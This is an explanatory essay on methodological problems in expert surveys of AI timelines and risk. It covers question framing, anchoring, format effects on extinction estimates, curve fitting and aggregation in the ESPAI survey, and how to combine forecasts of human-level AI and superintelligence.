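A blogger known as titotal worked out how far the numbers can drift apart. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely. She expects the panel to call progress rapid 90 percent of the time if it really is, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will say "rapid" is then

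0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36

She thinks there is a 23 percent chance that progress is rapid, but she should answer 36 percent. The difference comes mostly from cases where progress is not rapid but the panel wrongly judges that it is.

The institute's actual question asked for a share of panelists. If we treat the 90 and 20 percent as shares, her best answer depends on how the institute scores it. Under squared error, the rule it used, she should give the average, which is again 36 percent. Under absolute error, she should give 20 percent, the share she expects in the likelier case. If she had predicted under squared error that 23 percent of panelists would choose "rapid", her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4 percent.

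Few people do this algebra in the middle of a long survey. Many respondents probably just gave their own probability, and at least one said afterwards that he had. The institute's original summary would be roughly right about those respondents, but only by accident. Nobody can tell how many people read the question each way, so the 23 percent has no clear meaning.

One of the report's authors defended the design in the comments under the post, arguing that reasonable people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. There would then be no fact to score a direct answer against. The institute can, however, count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts of them, a method researchers call intersubjective resolution. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it does not justify reporting the answer as a belief about AI. By early December the institute had changed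 the wording. Murphy and colleagues now write in the report that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, which is accurate but less informative about 2030. Titotal proposed asking experts for both their own probability and a forecast of the panel's vote.

The answers to the institute's 2026 question about AGI are at least probabilities, but they are probabilities of a verdict by the panel, not of AGI itself.

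### Anchors

The same post also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one involved a good deal of progress, and there was no option for stagnation. The report's author pointed out that respondents who expected very little progress could still pick "slow" as the nearest match. But labeling one level of progress "slow" may suggest to other respondents where the normal range lies.

Psychologists call this anchoring. People's estimates stay close to a number or example they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

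It is unknown whether the LEAP menu had such an effect, because every respondent saw the same menu. The report's author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already been achieved in 2025, which suggests that not all of them accepted the labels without question. AI has since advanced quickly, especially in software, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because a menu can bias answers toward an outcome that later occurs.

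### Five percent or one in 15 million

The largest framing effect in this literature concerns human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found it in 2022 and 2023, alongside a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated existential risks. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whom it recruited through the online platform Prolific, according to its research director, Ezra Karger (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

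The graduates' first answers looked sensible. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, between the superforecasters' 1 percent and the experts' 6 percent. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2 percent. Karger at first thought the institute could have asked random people on the internet instead of experts.

The researchers then asked the same people again in a new format. They showed them a list of events with known probabilities, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

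The tiny figures are not reliable evidence of the graduates' real opinion. Taken literally, they mean that humanity is less likely to go extinct this century than a given baby is to become president. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number, perhaps meaning only that extinction was as unlikely as the form allowed them to say. The experiment also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

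But asking for a percentage also skews the answer. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* explains that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and to avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. When the true value is close to zero, there is far more room to err upward than downward. Karger recounts that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said that an optimist should lean toward a low number, and offered 15 percent.

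AI researchers might be less susceptible to wording than the general public, since they work with numbers. Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that respondents who write 5 percent do not mean a minuscule chance. Someone who thought the chance was 0.0001 percent and wanted to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and they probably did not all mean a tiny number. Those who had thought most about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and had probably come across other examples of rare events, gave figures similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's.

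That last observation is her strongest, although people who worry about a risk also tend to think about it more. Her argument from the survey's several wordings is weaker. ESPAI has three versions of its direct extinction question, which Grace and colleagues print in full. The median answer was 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI advances, 10 percent for the same outcome from human inability to control AI, and 5 percent for that outcome from AI advances within the next 100 years. Oddly, the question about loss of control got the highest figure, although it covers only some of the ways AI could cause the outcome. The answers are otherwise close, but all three versions ask for a percentage and none gives examples, so comparing them cannot show whether the format affects the answers. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried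 the new format on experts or superforecasters.

A 50 percent date is less exposed to this problem because it sits in the middle of the scale. It has a milder problem, which is that some answers of 50 percent may mean little more than "no idea". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people who type a probability into an empty box use 0, 50 and 100 percent more often than people who mark a point on a visual scale. The difference was largest among people who are less comfortable with numbers.

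### Reducing the effects

Researchers who specialize in eliciting expert judgments have procedures for this. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator trains the experts in probability and has each of them write down judgments privately before opening a discussion. The experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before a central one, to avoid anchoring on their best guess. In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts answer alone, compare and discuss their answers, and then answer again in private. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, also treats choosing elicitation tools and preparing forecasters as distinct tasks.

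Small changes to a question can also reduce overconfidence. In one set of experiments, researchers asked separately for a number that the true value had a 90 percent chance of exceeding and a number that it had a 90 percent chance of falling below. People were modestly less overconfident than when they were asked for both ends of a range at once.

A mass survey of busy researchers can't include training or a facilitator. Before sending the survey out, Grace's team has test respondents take it while saying aloud what they think each question means. The team also deliberately keeps several wordings of the same question, which reveals framing effects but doesn't remove them. Averaging the answers from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms gives a compromise that is still biased unless their errors happen to cancel.

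In the institute's tournament, experts and superforecasters argued for months, with prizes for the most useful explanations, and large differences remained. Discussion can expose a bad reason for an estimate, but it is less likely to expose the effect of a format that everyone in the discussion is using.

Karger's more promising idea is to test different formats on questions whose answers are known, such as how many Americans die from bee stings or lightning, and see which format produces the most accurate estimates. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate estimates of rare events than others. The best format for estimating deaths from bee stings may not be the best for estimating the risk of extinction, but the tests would at least give researchers a reason to prefer one answer over another that is 750,000 times smaller.

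## How many answers become one date

The 2023 ESPAI survey's result, 2047, is the year in which the average of 1,714 curves crosses 50 percent. The survey team drew all of those curves, and 2047 could have been the result even if no researcher had named it. About half the respondents answered the fixed-years form, and so named no year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a "median estimate", which wrongly suggests that half the respondents gave an earlier year and half a later one.

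### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, in either the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years form. (The fixed-years question about HLMI ended at 40 years and the others at 50. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, which they kept for consistency.)

The team first cleaned the data. If someone had typed "2033" instead of a number of years, the team changed it to 10. It threw out answers in which the probability fell over time, because a cumulative probability cannot fall. Some of these people had apparently divided 100 percent among the three dates, for example 60 percent for the first, 30 for the second and 10 for the third. Across all the milestones in the survey, the team removed at most 8 percent of the answers.

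They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard way to describe a waiting time, which cannot be negative but can be very long. Its cumulative curve starts at zero, climbs, and flattens out as it approaches 100 percent. Two numbers determine the whole curve: one sets its shape, and the other stretches it along the time axis. For each person, the team chose the two numbers that made the following sum as small as possible:

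squared error = Σ (*p* − *p̂*)²

Here *p* is a probability from the person's answer, *p̂* is the curve's probability for the same year, and the sum runs over the three points.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can be made to pass through two points but will usually miss a third. For example, someone might give full automation of labor a 10 percent chance within 40 years, 50 percent within 70 and 90 percent within 100, which were the median answers in the fixed-probabilities form. The gamma curve that passes through the second and third points gives only about 4 percent at 40 years. A gamma curve that came closer to 10 percent there would miss one of the other points, because gamma curves always stretch towards late dates and this person's answers are symmetrical around 70 years.

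Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found much worse cases. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. The fit removed nearly all of the respondent's doubt and multiplied the odds by 777. The squared-error penalty for this change is only about 0.01, the same as for moving an answer from 50 percent to 60, because both are shifts of about 10 percentage points.

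When a gamma curve cannot get close to all three points, minimizing squared error tends to produce a curve that fits two of them well and the third poorly. In the examples Adamczewski plotted, the poorly fitted point was always the 10 or the 90 percent answer. He judges that more than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor.

His remedy is to minimize a different quantity, the log loss:

log loss = −Σ [*p* log *p̂* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p̂*)]

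The second term grows without limit as *p̂* approaches 1 while *p* stays below 1, so a curve that turns "very likely" into "certain" incurs a large penalty. Measured from the score of a perfect fit, the penalty for the miss at 90 percent is now more than 25 times the penalty for the shift from 50 to 60.

Adamczewski also tried curves flexible enough to pass through all three points exactly. The method behind them is proprietary, though he has published the fitted curves. These curves seem a clear improvement, since the earlier analyses never gave a reason for choosing the gamma distribution, and without one it is hard to justify overriding what people said.

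Yet replacing the gamma distribution with flexible curves or other standard families made hardly any difference to the combined curve or the final date of 2047, and neither did changing the penalty. Most of the original fits were acceptable, which probably explains much of this, but Adamczewski admits that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

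With a curve for every respondent, the team took each year in turn and averaged the probabilities:

combined probability by year *t* = (1/*n*) × Σ (each person's probability by year *t*)

The average reached 50 percent in 2047.

Another way to combine the answers is to average the years. Müller and Bostrom could do this without fitting curves in their 2012 and 2013 survey, because they asked everyone for years. The answers for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. The mean is later because a few respondents chose very late years from a menu that ran to the year 5000.

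The choice between median and mean even changes which group of experts appears to expect the earliest date. The 100 most-cited authors had a median of 2050, which was tied for the latest of the four groups and ten years later than the median for participants in the AGI conferences. Their mean was 2072, the earliest of the four and one year before the AGI participants' mean. Both rankings are correct, because the most-cited authors had later typical answers but fewer extremely late ones.

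Müller and Bostrom excluded answers of "never" from their averages, including 2040 and 2081, although "never" is an opinion about the date, and the latest one possible. Of the 170 respondents, 7 (4.1 percent) ticked the "never" box for the 50 percent level and 28 (16.5 percent) ticked it for the 90 percent level.

A median can include "never" answers because it depends only on the order of the replies, and "never" ranks last. Adding the seven people would move the median three or four places down the order, which could make the date somewhat later than 2040. The 90 percent date of 2075 could shift more. If the other 142 respondents all named a year, the median for the whole group is at about the 60th percentile of the named years, and the published figures don't show how much later than 2075 that is.

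This does not work for the mean, because "never" is not a number. Suppose the seven "never" answers are entered as 5000, the last year on the menu, and the other 163 all gave dates. The mean for a 50 percent chance then rises from 2081 to about 2201. An analyst could get almost any later date by choosing a different year to stand for "never".

Averaging probabilities avoids most of this trouble. Someone who thinks HLMI will never arrive has a curve that stays at zero, which counts as a zero in the average for 2047. In 2023, Grace and colleagues entered "never" and "infinity" as 100 million years, whereas in 2022 they had used the largest number any other respondent gave. They report that the exact number used made no difference to the 2023 results. This is expected, because a curve that stays flat for 100 million years has the same value in 2047 as one that stays flat for a billion.

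Very few people wrote "never" in that survey. Adamczewski's tables give a mean of 457,000 years until a 90 percent chance of HLMI, almost exactly the mean that four entries of 100 million years would produce among the 875 people who answered that form. So about half a percent of respondents ruled out ever reaching 90 percent, compared with 16.5 percent a decade earlier. The mean for a 50 percent chance was 1,310 years, and a single entry of 100 million would have raised it above 100,000.

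Some of that drop may be a change of opinion, but the question format probably matters more. Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a "never" box to tick, while ESPAI gave them a blank for a number of years, where a doubter had to think of writing "never". Gamma curves add to the problem because they all eventually approach 100 percent. Someone who gives HLMI a 30 percent chance within 40 years, and thinks it will otherwise never come, still gets a curve on which it becomes practically certain. This hardly affects the combined forecast for the next few decades, but it makes the probabilities for later centuries too high. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking separately whether AGI will arrive and when.

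### What the median does

An analyst can also take the median of the curves. This can mean the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability, and Adamczewski noticed that the two give the same answer. He suspected this was a theorem but had not looked for a proof. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, had already shown that the two agree under certain conditions. They agree because, if more than half the curves have reached 30 percent by 2050, the middle probability for 2050 is at least 30 percent and the middle year for reaching 30 percent is no later than 2050.

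For every milestone Adamczewski checked, the median gives a lower probability than the mean in the early years and a higher one later. A few people with high probabilities pull the mean up in the early years, and a few with low probabilities pull it down later. The median doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are, so it makes the group look more certain about the timing than the mean does.

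The median works less well when opinion splits into camps. For 2080 and 2100, the researchers' probabilities for full automation of labor form one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. The median lies in whichever cluster is larger, so it can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. The mean stays between the clusters, at a value that few people hold but that reflects the split.

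Smaller forecasting exercises often combine answers without fitting curves. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the median of each person's median as the group forecast. This is easy to check by hand, but it discards what people said about their uncertainty. ESPAI would have to fit curves before using this method, because its fixed-years respondents never state a median.

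### Averaging odds

Very small probabilities all have nearly the same effect on a mean or a median. A forecast of 0.1 percent is a tenth of a forecast of 1 percent, but averaging either with a larger number gives almost the same result. Some forecasters therefore prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. To combine *n* forecasts, they multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result back into a probability.

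Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts:

| Two forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent and 10 percent | 5.5 percent | 3.2 percent |
| 0.1 percent and 10 percent | 5.05 percent | 1.0 percent |

In the first row, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, or about 0.0101 and 0.1111. Their product is 0.00112, and its square root is 0.0335, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2 percent. When the lower forecast falls to 0.1 percent, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds drops by two thirds.

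Whether it should drop depends on why the two people disagree. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain mean with the example of someone who has heard 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another and can't tell which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance is half of 1 percent plus half of 10 percent, or 5.5 percent. Suppose instead that one engineer says a bridge has a 30 percent chance of collapsing today, and another says one in a billion. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 50,000, which sounds safe enough. The mean gives 15 percent, and a driver who doesn't know which engineer to believe should stay off the bridge.

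The geometric mean makes more sense when each forecaster has a separate piece of the evidence and a very low number reflects something the others don't know. Disagreement about HLMI looks more like the bridge example. The researchers have read much of the same literature, and they seem to differ mainly about how much is still missing. Extreme answers may also come from overconfidence rather than knowledge, as Adamczewski points out, and the geometric mean does not discount them for that.

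The method fails on this survey because many ESPAI respondents wrote 0 or 100 percent. A forecast of 0 percent has odds of zero, and zero times anything is zero, so one such forecast makes the group's answer 0 whatever everyone else believes. A forecast of 100 percent has infinite odds and makes the group's answer 100. If both occur, the result is undefined. Many fitted curves also come so close to 0 or 100 percent that computer arithmetic treats them as equal to it. Computers store numbers more finely near zero than near one, so an extremely high probability gets rounded to certainty while an equally extreme low one does not get rounded to zero.

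One solution is to cap the extremes, for example by raising every value below 1 percent to 1 percent and lowering every value above 99 percent to 99. Statisticians call this winsorizing. Adamczewski does not use it for a headline figure, because the result depends heavily on the cap and the data give no basis for choosing one. He does use it to compare methods, and finds that the geometric mean of odds gives roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean when he caps everything at about 10 and 90 percent. Averaging probabilities, as the survey team does, is therefore a bit like counting anyone who is more than 90 percent sure, either way, as only 90 percent sure. This is a problem because the survey asks half its respondents when they will be 90 percent sure.

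### The same answers, 26 years later

Adamczewski's preferred analysis also combines the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (FAOL) and uses the median instead of the mean. These two changes matter far more than the choice of curve.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
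| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are his reconstruction of the original method, which gives a slightly earlier FAOL date than the published 2116. The mean FAOL curve doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843 because many researchers' curves stay near zero for centuries, and a mean can't reach 80 percent while more than a fifth of the curves are near zero.

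Nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from combining the two questions. Each question on its own has almost the same 50 percent date under his method as under the old one. Using the median instead of the mean affects the later part of the curve. The combined curve reaches 80 percent in 2103, before either of the original curves does, which could not happen if he had combined the questions but kept the mean.

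The Effective Altruism Forum post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* presented the 2073 date as a correction to the usual account. That goes too far, because the date adds no new information about what researchers think. It is also less certain than it looks, since Adamczewski says he has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in the median, which he chose mainly because it gives the same result in both directions.

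He is much surer that a chart should show how far the experts disagree. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of automation by 2103 ranges from 25 to 100 percent. He would have had to shade almost the entire plot to include 95 percent of the individual curves.

The survey didn't ask about 2103. The upper figure comes from extending the curve fitted to each person's answers, and these curves approach 100 percent the further they are extended. A gamma curve through typical HLMI answers, 50 percent within 20 years and 90 percent within 50, reaches about 98 percent after 80 years. A commenter under the forum post took the upper figure as a reason to doubt the experts, since at least a quarter of them seemed certain about an event eighty years away. Some respondents really are that confident, but part of the apparent certainty comes from the curve fitting.

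Adamczewski advises quoting two points on the curve rather than the 50 percent year, and none of his suggested summaries includes 2073. The shortest says that AI experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This leaves out the 40 percent chance that the combined forecast puts outside those years. The half of it that falls before 2048 matters most for anyone deciding how soon to prepare.

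His reason for combining tasks and occupations is practical. He expects readers to remember one number and, if the survey team offers two, to choose the one they like. He looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

The objection to the combined figure is that it may not describe anyone's opinion. Adamczewski acknowledges the purist's view that when answers depend so heavily on wording, expert opinion is undefined or unstable, not just spread out. He replies that the original analysis already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so a consistent purist would have to split those too.

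That reply is only partly convincing, because the two forms are different ways of asking about the same event, whereas "every task" and "all occupations" may bring different events to mind. The weights are also arbitrary. More than twice as many people answered about tasks, but Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers so that each question counts equally. Counting each person equally would have given more weight to the task question, which produced earlier dates. The combined curve also mixes HLMI answers, which assume no major disruption to science, with FAOL answers, which don't have to.

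AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended his report and its open code, which replaced a set of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. But the project has not adopted his single headline figure. The date it published from the 2024 round, 2042, is again for HLMI alone.

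## From human-level AI to superintelligence

ESPAI, like Müller and Bostrom's survey, asked when human-level AI would arrive and how likely superintelligence was within two years and within thirty years after that. Dating superintelligence requires combining the two answers.

Müller and Bostrom asked about machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". In ESPAI, AI Impacts asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and explained this as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median answers were:

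| Respondents | Within 2 years of human-level AI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | 10 percent | 75 percent |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 10 percent | 60 percent |
| AGI conferences | 15 percent | 90 percent |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 5 percent | 55 percent |
| Most-cited authors | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| ESPAI 2016 | 10 percent | 50 percent |
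| ESPAI 2022 | 10 percent | 60 percent |
| ESPAI 2023 | 10 percent | 60 percent |

Respondents from the AGI conferences raised the overall figure to 75 percent, just as they had made the date earlier. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI, but the most-cited authors gave that only an even chance. Individual answers also varied widely, with a mean of 62 percent for 30 years and a standard deviation of 35 points.

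The two surveys measured different gaps, because ESPAI's definition of human-level AI is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. That left less progress to make after human-level AI, yet ESPAI respondents gave a lower chance of it happening within 30 years. ESPAI's end point is also more demanding in covering "all professions" instead of "most", which may explain part of the difference. On the other hand, that end point would include a machine no cleverer than people that works at a thousandth of the price, which would not be superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

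In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the two-year answer makes no sense. He thinks the gap is zero years, because a machine built quite differently from a human, and better than humans at everything, would be more than a little better. This is convincing for most tasks, because by the time machines master the last one they will be far ahead on nearly all the others. But HLMI arrives when machines overtake people at the hardest remaining task, and their lead there may be small. Respondents who took "all professions" literally could reasonably expect machines to need more time to get far ahead at their weakest tasks. Mowshowitz's objection is much stronger against a long gap between HLMI and superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which requires superiority in only "virtually all" domains.

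The answers have changed little over the years. AI Impacts reports that the 30-year figure rose from 50 percent in 2016 to 60 percent in 2022, and 282 respondents in 2023 gave the same medians as in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but researchers apparently did not change their minds about how quickly human-level AI would be surpassed.

### The intelligence explosion questions

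One reason to expect a short gap is that AI could take over the work of improving AI. Each system would help design a better one, which would do the same job faster. An intelligence explosion is a runaway version of this process.

The ESPAI team gave each respondent either the superintelligence question or one of two related questions. In one of the related questions, respondents judged the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 people who judged this argument in 2023, 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about even odds, and 47 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

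The other question was how likely a dramatic speed-up in technology, such as a tenfold one, would be after HLMI. The median answers were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave it a substantial probability.

The researchers gave a tenfold speed-up an 80 percent chance and vastly superior machines a 60 percent chance. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be partly noise. The estimates are also compatible, because a million machines that run continuously and are only slightly better than human scientists might speed up research a great deal without any of them being superintelligent.

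### The chance for 2060

For superintelligence to exist by 2060, human-level AI has to arrive in some year, and the gap has to close in the time that remains. The combined probability is a sum over the possible arrival years *t*:

P(superintelligence by 2060) = Σ P(human-level AI arrives in year *t*) × P(gap is no longer than 2060 − *t* years)

The 2023 ESPAI curve gives HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, then climbs slowly to roughly 57 percent by 2060. We assume that the chance of superintelligence rises linearly from zero to 10 percent over the first two years after HLMI, then linearly to 60 percent at thirty years. Nobody asked about longer gaps between the two, so we assume that the chance stays at 60 percent after that. We also assume that the length of the gap does not depend on when HLMI arrives.

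| HLMI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Average chance that the gap closes by 2060 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 10 percent | 60 percent | 6 points |
| 2028 to 2037 | 20 percent | 56 percent | 11 points |
| 2038 to 2047 | 20 percent | 39 percent | 8 points |
| 2048 to 2060 | 7 percent | 18 percent | 1 point |
| Later or never | 43 percent | 0 percent | 0 points |

The total is 26 percent, less than half of the 57 percent for HLMI. About two thirds of it comes from the 30 percent chance that HLMI arrives by 2037, because a late arrival leaves little time to reach superintelligence.

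The straight lines are guesses, but they don't affect the total of 26 percent much. If the chance of closing the gap instead rises in proportion to the logarithm of time, quickly at first and then more slowly, the total is 30 percent. With straight lines that keep climbing after thirty years instead of stopping at 60 percent, it is about 27 percent.

The assumption that the gap has the same length whenever HLMI arrives is harder to defend. The gap might be shorter if HLMI arrives later, because the world would have more computing power to run and improve the new machines. If the gap is half as long for every arrival after 2037, the total rises to 31 percent.

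But the respondents' 60 percent presumably already averages over all the arrival dates they considered possible. If that average is right, a shorter gap after late arrivals implies a longer one after early arrivals, which contribute most of the total. If the chance of closing the gap is a quarter lower for arrivals by 2037 and about a tenth higher for later ones, the average stays at 60 percent, assuming HLMI eventually arrives, but the total falls to 23 percent. The opposite pattern is just as plausible, since an early arrival might be a sign that intelligence is easy to build. Reversing the adjustment gives a total of 29 percent.

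The first step is a much larger source of uncertainty. If we use the arrival dates for full automation of labor instead of those for HLMI, with the same gap, the chance of superintelligence by 2060 drops to about 10 percent. Using the newer HLMI date of 2042, while keeping the 10 percent chance by 2027 and the slow climb after the halfway point, raises it to about 29 percent. All of these calculations also mix an average of some people's curves with the median answers of others, so the 2023 figure can't be more precise than "roughly a quarter".

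### Why the medians do not add

Tim Urban got the 2060 date in Wait But Why by adding a guessed gap of 20 years to the median date of 2040 for human-level AI. Adding the two was a mistake, though 20 years was a fair reading of Müller and Bostrom's answers, because a straight line from a 10 percent chance at two years to a 75 percent chance at thirty crosses 50 percent after about 19 years.

A small example shows why. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 60 years, and the gap after it is equally likely to last 2, 10 or 50. The medians are 20 and 10, which add up to 30. There are nine equally likely combinations:

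| | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 10 years | Gap of 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in 10 years** | 12 | 20 | 60 |
| **AI in 20 years** | 22 | 30 | 70 |
| **AI in 60 years** | 62 | 70 | 110 |

Four of the nine totals are 30 years or less, so the chance of superintelligence by year 30 is 44 percent. The median total is 60 years, twice the sum of the medians. A long delay in either step makes superintelligence late, even if the other step is quick. Forecasts of both steps have long tails of this kind, so adding the medians usually gives a date that is too early.

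Adding the medians does work if the two waits always move together. If human-level AI arriving after 10 years always means a 2-year gap before superintelligence, 20 years means a 10-year gap, and 60 years means a 50-year gap, the totals are 12, 30 and 110. Their median is 30, which is the sum of the separate medians, 20 and 10. Someone who thinks that a single unknown, such as the difficulty of the whole problem, determines both waits can therefore come close to adding medians, but Urban didn't give this kind of reason.

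Applied to the survey data Urban used, the two-step rule gives a 41 percent chance of superintelligence by 2060. That figure reaches 50 percent around 2069 if the chance that superintelligence has followed human-level AI stops rising after thirty years, or around 2063 if that chance keeps rising at the same pace until it reaches certainty. Urban's date of 2060 was therefore only moderately early for the survey's respondents as a whole. But he also wrote that a large portion of the people who know most about the topic would call 2060 a very reasonable estimate, and for the most-cited authors in the survey, the rule gives only about a 22 percent chance by that year.

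Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict future events, illustrate the problem. In mid-2026, its users expected a "weak" AGI, a milestone that includes passing a Turing test and a school mathematics exam, in September 2027. They put the gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI at 28 months. Adding this gap to that date gives January 2030. But their median date for the first full general AI system, a more demanding milestone, was November 2030, so this method puts superintelligence ten months before full general AI.

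Some of this is because different crowds made the two forecasts, with about 1,900 people forecasting general AI and only 357 forecasting the gap. The tail of the gap forecast also matters, because a gap that may last half a century moves the median of the total well past the sum of the medians. The middle half of the gap forecast ran from 8 months to almost 10 years. In an earlier version of the forecast, on the page for *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the median was 30 months, with a 12 percent chance that the gap would exceed 50 years.

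### How much the definition matters

Scott Alexander gives an unusually complete set of forecasts in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, which is easier to achieve than HLMI because it leaves out physical work. He separately estimates the time from AGI to each of two kinds of superhuman AI.

| Forecast | 25 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 75 percent chance |
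|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Gap from AGI to AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| Gap from AGI to AI that could produce a century of technology in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

Different systems can together meet the first superhuman standard, such as a physics AI smarter than Einstein and a music AI smarter than Mozart. The second standard, which Alexander names after Bostrom, assumes the AI has its own laboratories and factories. If a system that met this standard appeared in 2030, the technology of 2031 would look like what was otherwise expected in 2130.

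The two-step rule converts these estimates into probabilities for 2060, with some assumptions about the parts of the curves he left out. If AGI has an 85 percent chance of arriving by 2060, and the chance of reaching the genius standard rises from 75 percent ten years after AGI to 90 percent after thirty, the chance of AI smarter than the top geniuses by 2060 is about 71 percent. That chance falls to 62 percent if AI never reaches the genius standard in the quarter of cases where it hasn't done so within ten years of AGI. The chance of AI that could produce a century of technology in a year is about 50 percent.

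That difference of about 20 points comes entirely from the definition, since the forecaster, the AGI dates and the method are the same. Someone who asked Alexander for his probability of "superintelligence by 2060" could honestly report either number.

His forecasts also show how large the error from adding medians can be. For the century-in-a-year standard, adding his median gap of 10 years to his median date of 2034 gives 2044. The two-step rule doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2060, because he sees a one-in-four chance that the gap will last more than 50 years.

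But the rule treats the two waits as independent, and Alexander probably doesn't. He thinks AI improving AI could make both short, and a shortage of computing power could make both long. If the waits were perfectly correlated, his median would be 2044 after all, and his probabilities for 2060 would rise to about 58 percent for the century standard and 77 percent for the genius standard. His actual estimates presumably lie between these figures and those for independent waits. In either case, the probabilities under the two definitions differ by almost 20 points.

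All of Alexander's dates assume no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. He gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop, and thinks such a pause could provide an extra 20 to 50 years. His overall probabilities for 2060 should therefore be lower than the ones calculated here.

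### What would make the gap short or long

The main argument for a short gap is that AI could do AI research. According to *A personal letter on transformative AI*, companies were using AI agents to speed up AI development by early 2026. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

These facts show that AI can supply research labor, but not how much plentiful labor would speed up progress if computing power were limited. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast. Progress depends on some combination of the two, and nobody has observed what happens when there is far more labor than computing power. He thinks the process could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

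Suppose that 40 percent of the time in an AI research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, and that smarter researchers can't shorten the wait. Even if AI eliminated the other 60 percent, the project would still take 40 percent as long as before, a speed-up of only 2.5 times. For the tenfold speed-up in the ESPAI questions, waiting could take up no more than a tenth of the original time. People who expect an explosion must therefore assume that AI would also reduce the number or cost of the experiments, perhaps by choosing them better or getting more out of each one.

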